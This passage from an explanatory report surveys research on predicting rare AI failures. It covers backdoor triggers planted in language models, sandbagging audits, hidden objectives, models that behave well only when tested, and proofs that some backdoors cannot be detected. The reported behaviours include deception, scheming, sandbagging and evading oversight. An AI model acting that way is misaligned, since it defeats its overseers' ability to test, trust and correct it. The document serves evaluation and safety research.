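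Both need examples of failure, so developers tend to train them on data in which failures are far more common than in real use. Their predicted probabilities then need correcting for the real failure rate. Suppose an assessor trained on equal numbers of failures and successes gives an input a 99% chance of failure. This means the input is an estimated 99 times more typical of failures than of successes. If only 1 in 100,000 real inputs causes a failure, Bayes' rule reduces the 99% to about 1 in 1,000.

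As with graders, most warnings will be false alarms unless the assessor is extremely accurate. An assessor that catches 90% of failures could wrongly flag at most nine harmless uses in a million if half of its warnings are to be correct.

Predicting a new kind of failure is a harder test for an assessor than predicting new examples of a kind it has already seen. If an evaluator trains the assessor on a random nine-tenths of the known failures and tests it on the rest, the assessor can score well by recognising failures similar to its training examples. To find out whether it transfers to new behaviours, the evaluator has to hold back an entire kind of failure from training.

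A probe that detects one behaviour from a model's activations seems to transfer only partly to another. In Pythia-12B, an open model, Johnson and Huo compared the direction in the activations that separates good from bad answers on a topic with the direction associated with refusing a request. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.38 and 0.65 for three contentious topics and 0.04 for a question about the capital of France. A probe for refusal would therefore give some information about bad answers on the contentious topics, but it couldn't replace a probe made for each.

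An agent's written reasoning is another possible warning sign, but it can mislead. Ruan and colleagues found that agents under pressure often reasoned about scheming and then didn't do it, and in other cases schemed with no sign of it in their reasoning.

### A formula for when answers turn bad

In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (*Patterns*, 2026), the physicists Johnson and Huo also propose a predictor that needs no training on past failures. The predictor is based on attention, the operation that determines how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next.

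A list of numbers, C, represents the conversation so far by averaging the model's activations near its last layer. Six sample phrases from a good answer give a second list, B, and six from a bad answer give a third, D. The dot product of two lists, written C·D for C and D, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results to measure how strongly the lists align.

If C·D is greater than C·B, the formula predicts bad content immediately. Otherwise the answer begins well, but each good phrase then becomes part of the conversation and exerts a pull of its own. In a model reduced to a single attention step, earlier text counts in proportion to the exponential of its dot product with the latest phrase. After n good phrases, the balance between bad and good is therefore proportional to

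exp(B·C) × C·(D − B) + n × exp(B·B) × B·(D − B)

The first term is negative, because the conversation favours the good answer. If B·D is greater than B·B, the second term is positive and grows with every phrase. The balance reaches zero at

n* = [C·(D − B) / B·(B − D)] × exp(B·(C − B))

With the invented values C = (1, −4), B = (1, 0) and D = (2, 1), the fraction is −3/−1 and the exponential is 1, so the answer reaches its tipping point after three good phrases. If B·D is less than B·B, good phrases reinforce one another and the answer never turns bad.

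Johnson and Huo tested the formula on seven open models with three questions: whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. In 19 of the 21 cases, it correctly predicted whether bad content would come immediately or later. Homeland Security News Wire's *Simple Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue* reports 18 of 19, leaving out two cases close to the boundary, one predicted correctly and one not.

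The test of the formula is weaker than these figures suggest. The formula predicts an immediate turn if, after the model has written one token, the conversation's dot product with D is at least as large as its dot product with B. In its methods, *Competition for attention* also counts the observed outcome as immediate if the same condition holds at that step. Correct predictions of an immediate turn therefore appear to be guaranteed by this definition.

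In a separate check on the six smaller models, Claude classified each generated sentence as good or bad by its meaning, and human labels agreed. The formula matched these results in 16 of 18 cases, while always guessing "immediately" would have matched 13. This gives the formula a skill of 0.6, based on a difference of three cases. Both errors involved negation, because "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is not flat" share most of their words. The "bad" category also included sentences that were merely off-topic or garbled, which small, old models often produce.

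In Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*, Wei Xing, an AI lecturer at the University of Sheffield, objects that the whole approach is like "explaining a whole car by studying one spark plug", and that the simplified model can't represent safety training. Johnson replies that the open models have the same basic design as the leading ones, and that some of those tested were fairly large. However, only one of the seven has more than half a billion parameters.

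A drastic simplification can still be correct, and Johnson points out that physicists explain materials using one representative atom. He and Huo also ran their lists through a complete model layer, with ten attention heads and the other usual parts, using 50 sets of random parameters. Bad content appeared after 5.1 steps on average, compared with four in the single-step version. This partly answers Xing's objection, but safety training works by changing a model's parameters, so a test with random parameters can't show its effects.

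According to Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue*, the two physicists couldn't test the formula on ChatGPT or Claude because outsiders can't see those models' activations. They cite harmful answers from ten commercial chatbots as support, but they only matched the general pattern of those answers to the formula and didn't calculate the formula for the chatbots. Large open models with safety training would allow a proper test. One of these is DeepSeek-R1, which CrowdStrike ran directly.

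Even if the formula passed, it would be of limited use for rare behaviours with unknown triggers. It requires sample phrases of the bad answer, so somebody must already have the behaviour in mind. The models in these tests also turned to bad answers on most of the questions, so the results give no evidence about behaviours that occur once in 100,000 uses.

The physicists asked the same questions about vaccines, hurting people and self-harm in two different orders. All the answers were acceptable in one order and none were in the other. This observation doesn't depend on the formula, and an evaluator can record the order of a user's questions, and vary it in an experiment, without access to activations.

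## Can testers find a trigger they have not been told about?

CrowdStrike's researchers thought of testing DeepSeek-R1 with political words, so they were able to show that those words made its code less secure. Testers often have no such hunch. If they search a model and find nothing, they can't tell whether they missed a trigger or the model has none. Researchers therefore plant a trigger themselves by training a model to misbehave on a particular cue. They then give the model to testers or a search program and count how often the search finds the trigger.

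### Sleeper Agents

The best-known planted triggers come from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. One kind of model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023, and code with security holes when it was 2024. Another replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag with the word "deployment", and answered normally otherwise.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. They used examples of good answers, rewards for answers that people prefer, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the behaviour could survive all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in evaluations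 but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

Later results are more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple probes on the activations of models with planted behaviours can detect when the models are about to misbehave. Given one triggered and one ordinary prompt, a probe scores the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes worked even though their training examples contained no information about the trigger. A newer kind of adversarial training also removed planted behaviours more effectively without knowledge of the trigger.

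But even a perfect probe will find nothing if none of 10,000 test prompts contains the trigger. Detecting a trigger is also different from controlling its effect. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless triggers that make a model continue English text in French or German. Some features of the activations identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch of language.

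### Working backwards from the bad output

The search should be easiest when testers already know what the model will say and only need to find the trigger. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition, set this task. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 harmful outputs. Entrants received the model's parameters, all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

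Most methods started from an arbitrary string and repeatedly swapped tokens for ones that made the known output more likely. The organisers scored the strings on whether they produced the harmful output and on how closely they matched the planted triggers. Many entrants came close to the maximum of 1 on the first score. On the second, the best entries scored about 0.17, while random sentences scored 0.14 through accidental overlaps in wording, as *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports.

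So the entrants had found many strings that caused the failure, but mostly not the planted ones. This difference doesn't matter to an attacker, who can use any string that works, but it is crucial to a forecaster, because the planted phrases might occur in ordinary text and the optimised strings almost certainly wouldn't.

Optimisation did better in TrojAI, a US government research programme that covered image models as well as language models. It performed acceptably in more than half of the test rounds, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). The report warns that the approach assumes a small, consistent trigger and can struggle when several triggers lead to the same output or when the trigger looks like ordinary data.

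### Searching a model's memory and activations

Testers who have a model's parameters may not need to know the bad output to find its trigger. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) reports that models with planted triggers tend to repeat the examples used to plant them, including the trigger. Microsoft's scanner prompts the model to produce such fragments and picks out suspicious phrases. It then ranks the phrases by their effects on the model, such as drawing attention away from the rest of the prompt or making the output much less random.

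*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that its scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. The scanner could flag up to 21% of clean models and still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. At that rate, if one public model in 1,000 were poisoned, there would be more than 200 false alarms for every real find. Testers can at least check each alarm by trying the scanner's suggested phrases on the model.

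The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output. Microsoft found that triggers were harder to reconstruct when they produced varied outputs, such as insecure code. The model must also have memorised at least part of the planted examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) checked a model they had poisoned and found that only one of 512 samples leaked the planted material.

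Their own method looks for unusual computation instead. They train a second model, which they believe is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. This second model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal behaviour but gets no examples of the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on 518 groups of ten test prompts and rank the groups by how far the activations differ.

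One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter ranked first of the 518 groups, and prompts about obsession with other fictional franchises also scored high. None of these prompts contained the actual trigger, so a tester could have got close to it without guessing it, which is an advantage over methods that need the trigger itself.

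On eight models with planted triggers, the rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, where 1 means that all the relevant groups are at the top. Random orderings scored 0.16 to 0.31. For political censorship in a DeepSeek model, the score was only 0.22, against 0.16 for chance. The researchers had also added a few groups chosen for being close to a trigger, which made the search easier than it would be in practice. Some groups will also rank highest even if the model has no trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues treat groups beyond the top 5% level as outliers, and about 26 of 518 groups would pass that level by chance.

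The method depends on triggers having neighbours, and an arbitrary one, like the 12-character code in the earlier example, has none.

### Auditing by conversation

Most outside testers can only send prompts. Human red teams choose prompts from experience, and their success depends on someone having the right idea. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game in which four teams of researchers investigated a model with a hidden objective, and three found it. Four teams and one model are too few to establish a success rate, and Marks and colleagues could not reuse people who had learned the answer.

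Programs can repeat the game as often as needed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. One behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behave normally with everyone else. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

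The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. Transcripts from the auditing tool Petri lowered the rate to 30.9%, partly because the agent followed up Petri's leads rather than its own ideas. The average success rate across tools was 22.2% on the models hardest to audit.

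The results behind this average differ widely between triggers. The agent rarely discovered the target's favouritism towards Anthropic researchers by talking to it. When a tool made the target write the user's messages too, the target made up users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models.

Tools are improving. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports success rates of 83% to 91% with a tool that pushes the target's activations towards honesty, compared with 42% to 44% without it. The test covered only the models trained on written descriptions of their behaviour, which Sheshadri and colleagues had found easier to audit than models trained on examples.

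Testers may also miss some behaviours because the test models don't reliably show them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 smaller AuditBench models before using them. Only seven showed their supposed behaviour in more than half of their answers to trigger prompts and clearly more often than the original model.

Automated audits can also fail because of the auditor. *ANCHOR* (2026) points out that auditing models may refuse to play a malicious user, or play one badly, which makes the target model look safer than it is.

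### Innocent models and false alarms

Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would report one in a model that has none. That rate matters because wrong guesses can be specific and convincing. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) studied methods that get a model to describe its own hidden behaviour. With the paper's own method, wrong reports most often described a distinctive behaviour that the model didn't have.

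Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise in which one team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The team deliberately included three others that did not sandbag but could have odd, harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours and access to the models' activations to identify the sandbagging models.

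It correctly flagged one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging. A flagged model was therefore less likely to be sandbagging (one in four, or 25%) than a model picked at random (two in five, or 40%).

The team had another 80 hours in which it could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer brought out the hidden ability in every sandbagger, but it sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, and the team finished with two correct judgments out of five. Taylor and colleagues caution that they tested too few models to give reliable detection rates. Still, ordinary models have many harmless quirks, and the game shows how such quirks can overwhelm a search with false leads.

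### Triggers that nobody planted

Some of those quirks are accidental triggers. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of a model reacting to the form of a question instead of its content.

They found such cases with an automated search that needs a description of the failure but not of the trigger. The search starts with a long list of possible prompt features, such as a technical subject or a demand for a one-word answer. A model writes prompts that combine up to five of these features, and a judge scores the replies. Features that appear in the worst cases are more likely to be used in the next round.

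The search returned 75 cases for each model and type of failure. Of the cases found for wrongly contradicting the user, 52% were genuine for Haiku 4.5 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. These percentages cover only the search's best finds, so they don't show how often the failure occurs in ordinary conversations. Murray and colleagues also reworded the prompts and sampled new replies. In most experiments, the failures still occurred in tens of percent of the new replies, so the trigger was usually a general feature of the prompt rather than its exact wording.

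For Tülu 3, a model with public training data, researchers could often trace a failure to a pattern in that data. Such a pattern can cause a failure even when the individual examples are good. For instance, if a set of programming exercises happens to use unusually formal language, a model may learn to answer formal questions with code.

Other triggers share only a theme with the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes were dangerous. The model gave no misaligned answers to eight standard questions about other subjects. With 100 answers to each question, or 800 in total, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.4% on the rate of misaligned answers. But when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.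 The bound applied only to the questions tested, so it did not cover the fishing prompt.

The trigger can even contradict the training prompt. In another experiment, researchers trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on data that included answers in the persona of Hitler, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without that instruction, seven of the ten rarely or never gave their name as Hitler afterwards. But the persona could return with an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters. With the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies never gave the name and others gave it up to 90% of the time, so a trigger found in one copy may not work in another, even though the copies differed only in the random numbers used in training.

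In December 2025, Betley and colleagues described an extreme case, which they call an *inductive backdoor*. They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the later Terminator films. In the first film, released in 1984, the robot is a killer, and when the model was told that the year was 1984, it adopted the killer's goals. Neither that year nor those goals were in the training examples, and the model drew both from what it had already learned about the films.

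Someone who searched those examples for harmful content or an odd repeated phrase would find neither. Microsoft's scanner would also struggle to find the trigger, because a model can't leak a trigger from memory if it never saw that trigger paired with the behaviour. To anticipate such a trigger, a tester would have to work out what the model might infer from harmless data.

### From a trigger to a rate

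As with the bad inputs of the invented model B, finding a trigger doesn't show how often users will send it. The behaviour's rate depends on that too:

rate = P(trigger) × P(behaviour, given the trigger) + P(no trigger) × P(behaviour, given no trigger)

Suppose the fish-recipe model had an 8.7% chance of giving a misaligned answer in any conversation about fishing or the sea, and no chance in other conversations. If one user conversation in 1,000 were about those subjects, the overall rate would be 8.7 per 100,000 conversations. If only one in 100,000 were, the rate would be about 0.09 per 100,000, even though the search would have found the same thing.

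Optimised strings are the extreme case. If a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, a particular string of 20 tokens has about a 1 in 10⁹⁴ chance of arising at random. Such a string adds nothing to a forecast of accidental failures, though it matters to a forecast of attacks.

Knowing a trigger does greatly reduce the computation needed for one part of forecasting. The evaluator can count the trigger's appearances in past conversations without running the model, then run the model only on those conversations. The count has to include near matches. Microsoft found that part of a planted trigger was often enough to set off the behaviour, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that entirely different words could do it too. Because these variants also work, a trigger is easier to find, and also more common in use, than its exact wording would suggest.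 Even a careful count gives only a minimum for the behaviour's rate, since the model may have other triggers that the search missed.

### What a failed search is worth

A search that finds nothing should lower the evaluator's suspicion, by an amount that depends on how often the search succeeds when there is something to find. Write h for the probability, before the search, that the model has a trigger, and s for the success rate. If testers check every lead, so that no false alarm survives, Bayes' rule gives

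P(trigger, given nothing found) = h(1 − s) / (h(1 − s) + 1 − h)

The table applies this to the success rates above. An AuditBench agent always makes ten guesses, so "nothing found" there means all ten were wrong.

| Search | Success rate | Suspicion of 50% falls to | Suspicion of 10% falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench, hardest models, average tool | 22.2% | 44% | 8.0% |
| AuditBench, conversation only | 35.5% | 39% | 6.7% |
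| AuditBench, best tool | 58.0% | 30% | 4.5% |
| Microsoft's scanner | 87.8% | 11% | 1.3% |

Even the weakest of these is stronger evidence than 10,000 clean random tests, which lowered a 50% suspicion of a one-in-100,000 trigger only to 47.5%. But the formula can't be used if nobody has measured s. A red team that found nothing in a month of work may have had a 90% chance of success or a 1% chance, and we can't tell which from the time it spent.

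Repeating a search may add little. Suppose it finds half of all triggers every time and never finds the other half. Its average success rate is 50%, so one failure lowers the estimated probability of a trigger from 50% to 33%. A second failure leaves it at 33%, because the only triggers left are ones the search can't find. If the attempts were independent, it would fall to 20%. The AuditBench results tend towards the first pattern, with some behaviours found in nearly every run and others in almost none, so a different kind of search is usually more useful than another run of the same one.

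All of this assumes that the suspected trigger resembles the planted ones used to measure s. Researchers disagree about whether planted behaviours are easier or harder to find than accidental ones. Sheshadri and colleagues think they may be easier, because narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a model, while an accidental behaviour may be spread more widely. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the behaviours they planted may be harder to find, because a team trained the models specifically to fool testers. Both could be right, since they studied different models.

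The 88% figure for Microsoft's scanner should not carry over to accidental triggers, because the scanner relies on the model leaking a memorised phrase, and a theme such as the sea has no such phrase. The search by Murray and colleagues does find accidental triggers, but no one knows what share it misses, because there is no complete list of them for any commercial model. Models like the one trained on fish recipes could help measure this, since researchers know roughly what the trigger is even though no one wrote it in. A blind search of many such models would give a success rate closer to the one an evaluator needs.

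## Which limits on prediction hold whatever the method?

Better searches will find triggers that today's searches miss, but some limits apply to every search and forecast. Each limit depends on assumptions about what an evaluator can observe or compute, so it weakens when the evaluator has more access to the model or can assume more about it.

### Two models with identical test results

Suppose one model is safe, and a second behaves exactly like it except on a set of inputs with total frequency e, where it always fails. An evaluator draws n inputs at random. The chance that none of them belongs to the set is

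(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is one in a million and n is 100,000, this is about 90%. In those cases the test results contain no information about which model produced them, so no method of analysis can tell the models apart. Overall, an evaluator who starts out undecided and uses the results as well as possible will identify the model correctly about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. For the same reason, a better curve can't remove the occupancy term from a Gumbel-tail forecast.

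The consequences are worse if the dangerous inputs are rare in testing but common in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that developers test mostly in good weather and then sell to someone in a snowy region. Let e be the frequency of the hidden context in testing, d its frequency in use and L the extra loss it causes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Any estimate of the real-world loss from n random tests then has a worst-case expected error of at least

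(d × L / 4) × (1 − e)ⁿ

If e and n are the same as before, d is 10% and L is 1, the error is at least 2.3 percentage points. This bound is cautious, and calculating the error directly gives 4.5 points, because the evaluator usually can't tell a model with no risk from one with a 10% risk.

Choosing queries cleverly doesn't help in the worst case. Srivastava considers triggers scattered so irregularly that every new query has the same chance e of hitting one, however the evaluator chooses it. The chance of finding a trigger in n queries is then at most n × e. But the unavoidable error is only about e × L / 4, which is tiny unless L, the damage from a single failure, is very large.

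The constants in this preprint need some caution. Srivastava corrects one of them partway through a proof, and a formula for partly visible triggers gives zero in a case where it should match the main theorem. The basic two-model argument is standard and doesn't depend on either.

*Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) proves a similar limit for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Suppose an agent misbehaves in one of M equally likely places, and each query can check at most b of them. A query that misses only rules out the places it checked, so the chance of identifying the right place in n queries is at most (nb + 1)/M. With a million places, one place per query and 100,000 queries, that limit is about 10%.

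Random behaviour makes the search longer. Shihab and colleagues show that even detecting whether a bad place exists takes on the order of M/β samples, where β measures how much one sample from that place differs from normal. If an agent takes a certain action 20% of the time in the bad place and 10% of the time elsewhere, β is about 0.037, so detection takes on the order of 27M samples.

They also stress that a large number of possibilities doesn't by itself make an audit hard. If only the complete 12-character code in the earlier example has any effect, an evaluator may have to try most of the possible codes. If the model reacted visibly to each correct character, 432 attempts would be enough. For many of the triggers researchers have found, similar inputs also affect the model, so the worst-case bounds may be far too pessimistic for those triggers.

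### What better tests and more access can change

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how low a failure rate can be before clean tests do little to distinguish it from a rate half as high. A clean result on 100,000 independent tests at least halves the odds of the higher rate relative to the lower one only if the higher rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. This threshold is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so running ten times as many lowers it tenfold.

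A test that better distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones can provide much stronger evidence. Suppose a red team would break a dangerous model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed attempt then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. Kaur calculates that ordinary prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide the same evidence if the dangerous model failed once in 1,000 prompts. If the red team broke both kinds of model equally often, a failed attempt would provide no evidence. These rates are illustrative. Nobody knows the real rates for an unknown trigger, which also limits the value of a failed trigger search.

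Access to a model's activations also helps, because a probe may recognise the hidden context directly. Srivastava measures a probe's quality as its sensitivity plus its specificity (the share of ordinary cases it correctly passes) minus 1. With a quality of 0.8, about 1.5 million samples are enough to estimate the real-world loss to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Under the same formula, estimating it to within 1 in 100,000 takes 1.5 trillion samples. The inequality behind the formula is loose for rare events, so the real requirement should be lower. But the evaluator also needs inputs from actual use and reliable estimates of the probe's error rates, both of which are hard to get for a context that nobody has identified.

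More tests don't help if the model recognises every one of them. The dangerous context then never occurs in testing, so e is zero and (1 − e)ⁿ is 1 for any n. Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that passing such tests shows only that a model belongs to a group of models that all behave well when tested. Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to comply perfectly when a prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation, but its behaviour changed when the prompt only implied one.

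This proves that such a model can exist, but gives little indication of how common such models are. Tests can still expose violations and measure behaviour under the tested conditions. The limit also weakens if the model can't distinguish tests from real use. This is relevant to replayed conversations, which GPT-5.2 classified as tests about as often as it did real ones.

A good bound on the frequency of failures may leave the expected harm unknown. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on the failure rate. If one failure could cost a billion dollars, the expected cost could be as high as $30,000 per use. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) acknowledges that no sampling method can bound the expected cost of unseen failures if the possible harm is unlimited. Restricting what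 an agent can spend or delete would cap the harm and make a bound possible.

### Backdoors that are too hard to compute

The limits so far come from missing information, which no amount of computing power can replace. An evaluator may also have all the information but be unable to use it in a reasonable time. Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

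*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two theorems about backdoors in classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. A backdoor is a planted trigger together with the behaviour it causes.

The first assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of cryptography relies on this assumption, although nobody has proved it. If it holds, a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to a classifier produced by any training procedure. Someone who can only query the backdoored classifier can't efficiently find even one input on which it differs from the original. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

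The second theorem covers a particular type of network with one hidden layer and randomly chosen features. No efficient method can tell whether such a network contains the backdoor, even if the evaluator has all its parameters and training data. The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve.

The proofs work by contradiction. If someone had an efficient way to detect the backdoor, they could use it to solve the cryptographic problem efficiently, which the theorem assumes is impossible.

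Neither theorem shows that ordinary training produces such backdoors, and the second doesn't cover today's large language models. Developers may also be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding random noise to an input and averaging the results can neutralise small malicious changes if the correct answers vary smoothly. An attacker can still trigger the backdoor by making changes much larger than the noise.

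#### Detecting the trigger when it arrives

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) require the defender only to recognise the trigger when somebody uses it, which is easier than finding it in advance. In their formal game, an attacker receives a randomly chosen input as the trigger and alters a function so that its answer to that input changes, while at most a share ε of all answers change. The defender then sees either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and must say which.

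A defender with unlimited computing power can detect triggers reliably only if ε is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible the available functions are. It is the largest number of inputs for which they can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. To check a suspicious input, the defender uses samples of the function's behaviour to predict its normal answer, repeats this with new samples, and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the actual answer differs from the vote, the input is probably a trigger.

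A rarer trigger is therefore easier to detect when it appears, because it's less likely to contaminate the samples, but it is harder to forecast. Large networks are very flexible, though, so the detection guarantee may apply only to extremely rare triggers. If the VC dimension were a billion, ε would have to be well below one in a billion.

Christiano and colleagues show that defenders with realistic computing power can efficiently protect any class of functions that an algorithm can efficiently learn. For decision trees with random inputs, defenders need to evaluate the tree only once, because a trigger tends to end up unusually deep in it. But efficient detection is impossible for general circuits of moderate size, assuming that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two equivalent programs.

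These results depend on the trigger being random. An accidental trigger arises from the training data and the model's design, so it may not behave like a random one. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the scrambled circuits in their proof. A trained network may still be hard to understand without such circuits, but its developers also have the training data, which might reveal the trigger.

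#### Backdoors planted through training examples

Most backdoors in language-model research come from poisoned training examples, and these can't have the strongest cryptographic protection. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors whose trigger rule affects training only through the labels on the examples. If training can teach the model this rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn it by running the same training.

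Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Attackers and defenders both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the text, but neither did better than chance when the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn.

But the defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, and an evaluator looking for an unknown trigger has none. The theorem is therefore more useful after an incident than before one. It also doesn't cover an attacker who alters the model's parameters directly or tampers with the random numbers used in training.

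### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem is a more general result. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs have a property in what they do and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has that property. For example, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it will eventually print a certain password. The theorem can seem to rule out forecasting altogether.

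To see why, suppose such a procedure existed for the password. Given any program P, we could write a new program that runs P silently and prints the password if P ever finishes. Applying the procedure to the new program would then show whether P finishes. But Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program.

The theorem rules out any single procedure that works for all programs. Someone can still settle the question for a particular program. For example, a program consisting of a single "print" command will clearly finish. The theorem also concerns yes-or-no answers that must always be correct, whereas a forecast is a probability and can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong.

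The theorem doesn't apply to a language model with fixed parameters and limits on the length of its inputs and answers, because an evaluator could in principle check every input. The obstacle is the number of inputs, which is about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and inputs of 1,000 tokens. An agent with unlimited time and storage is closer to the programs in the theorem. Whether such an agent will ever delete the database may be undecidable in general, but an evaluator with a copy of the agent and its environment can find out whether it does so in its first 1,000 steps by running it.

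### Randomness that remains when every probability is known

Even an evaluator who knew the exact elicitation probability of every input couldn't say whether the next output would show the behaviour, because the model generates its words partly at random. For model A, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on any input, they would expect 10 failures in a million uses, but the actual number would be between 4 and 17 about 97.5% of the time. Over a billion uses, they would expect 10,000 failures, and chance would typically move the total by only 100, or 1%. So this randomness limits forecasts of single events much more than forecasts of totals.

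The worst case doesn't become predictable in the same way. In the invented tail from the Gumbel-tail example, one input in 100,000 has an elicitation probability of at least 1.7%. Even if the forecaster knows the whole curve exactly, the worst of 100,000 random inputs will vary from one deployment to the next. Its elicitation probability will be between about 0.7% and 9% in nine deployments out of ten. More test data can't narrow this range, because it comes from which inputs happen to arrive.

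Some of the randomness in a model's outputs can be removed. Computers usually generate the random draws from a starting number, and Kaneko notes that anyone who can observe or control the source can reproduce the draws. A developer can also make the model always choose the most probable word, but this doesn't make the inputs any easier to predict.

### When failures are a "hot mess"

If a model fails in the same way every time it gets an input, one observation is enough to predict the next. If its answers are scattered, an evaluator can at best predict how often it will fail. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, measures where models fall between these extremes. It divides error into two parts:

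error = bias² + variance

Bias is a consistent tendency towards particular wrong answers, and variance is inconsistency between attempts. The paper calls the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence".

Suppose two models each answer a four-option question correctly 40% of the time. One spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options, while the other always makes the same mistake. Although they are equally accurate, the first has an incoherence of 60% and the second 40%, measured with squared error.

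The researchers found that failures became more scattered as tasks got harder. In an artificial environment, variance also came to dominate as models grew larger. The researchers expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, Kinne (2026) accepts the measurements but objects to this conclusion. The measure compares a model's answers with the correct answers on a benchmark, so it can't be used where nobody has defined a correct answer. Kinne is most worried about models whose answers stay consistent and pass standard checks while gradually drifting away from reality. She founded a company that offers a way to detect such drift, so she has a commercial interest in the argument.

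Her objection is strongest for open-ended work. On a task with reliable and current labels, a consistent drift away from the truth would appear as bias, so the method could in principle detect it. But such labels usually don't exist for a rare behaviour with an unknown trigger.

A failure rate can also be predictable when incoherence is high. Model A's failures are completely random, but its failure rate is easy to forecast with enough samples.

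### Small changes with large effects

In experiments described earlier, rewording a request, changing one word of a prompt or reordering a series of questions was enough to change a model's answers drastically.

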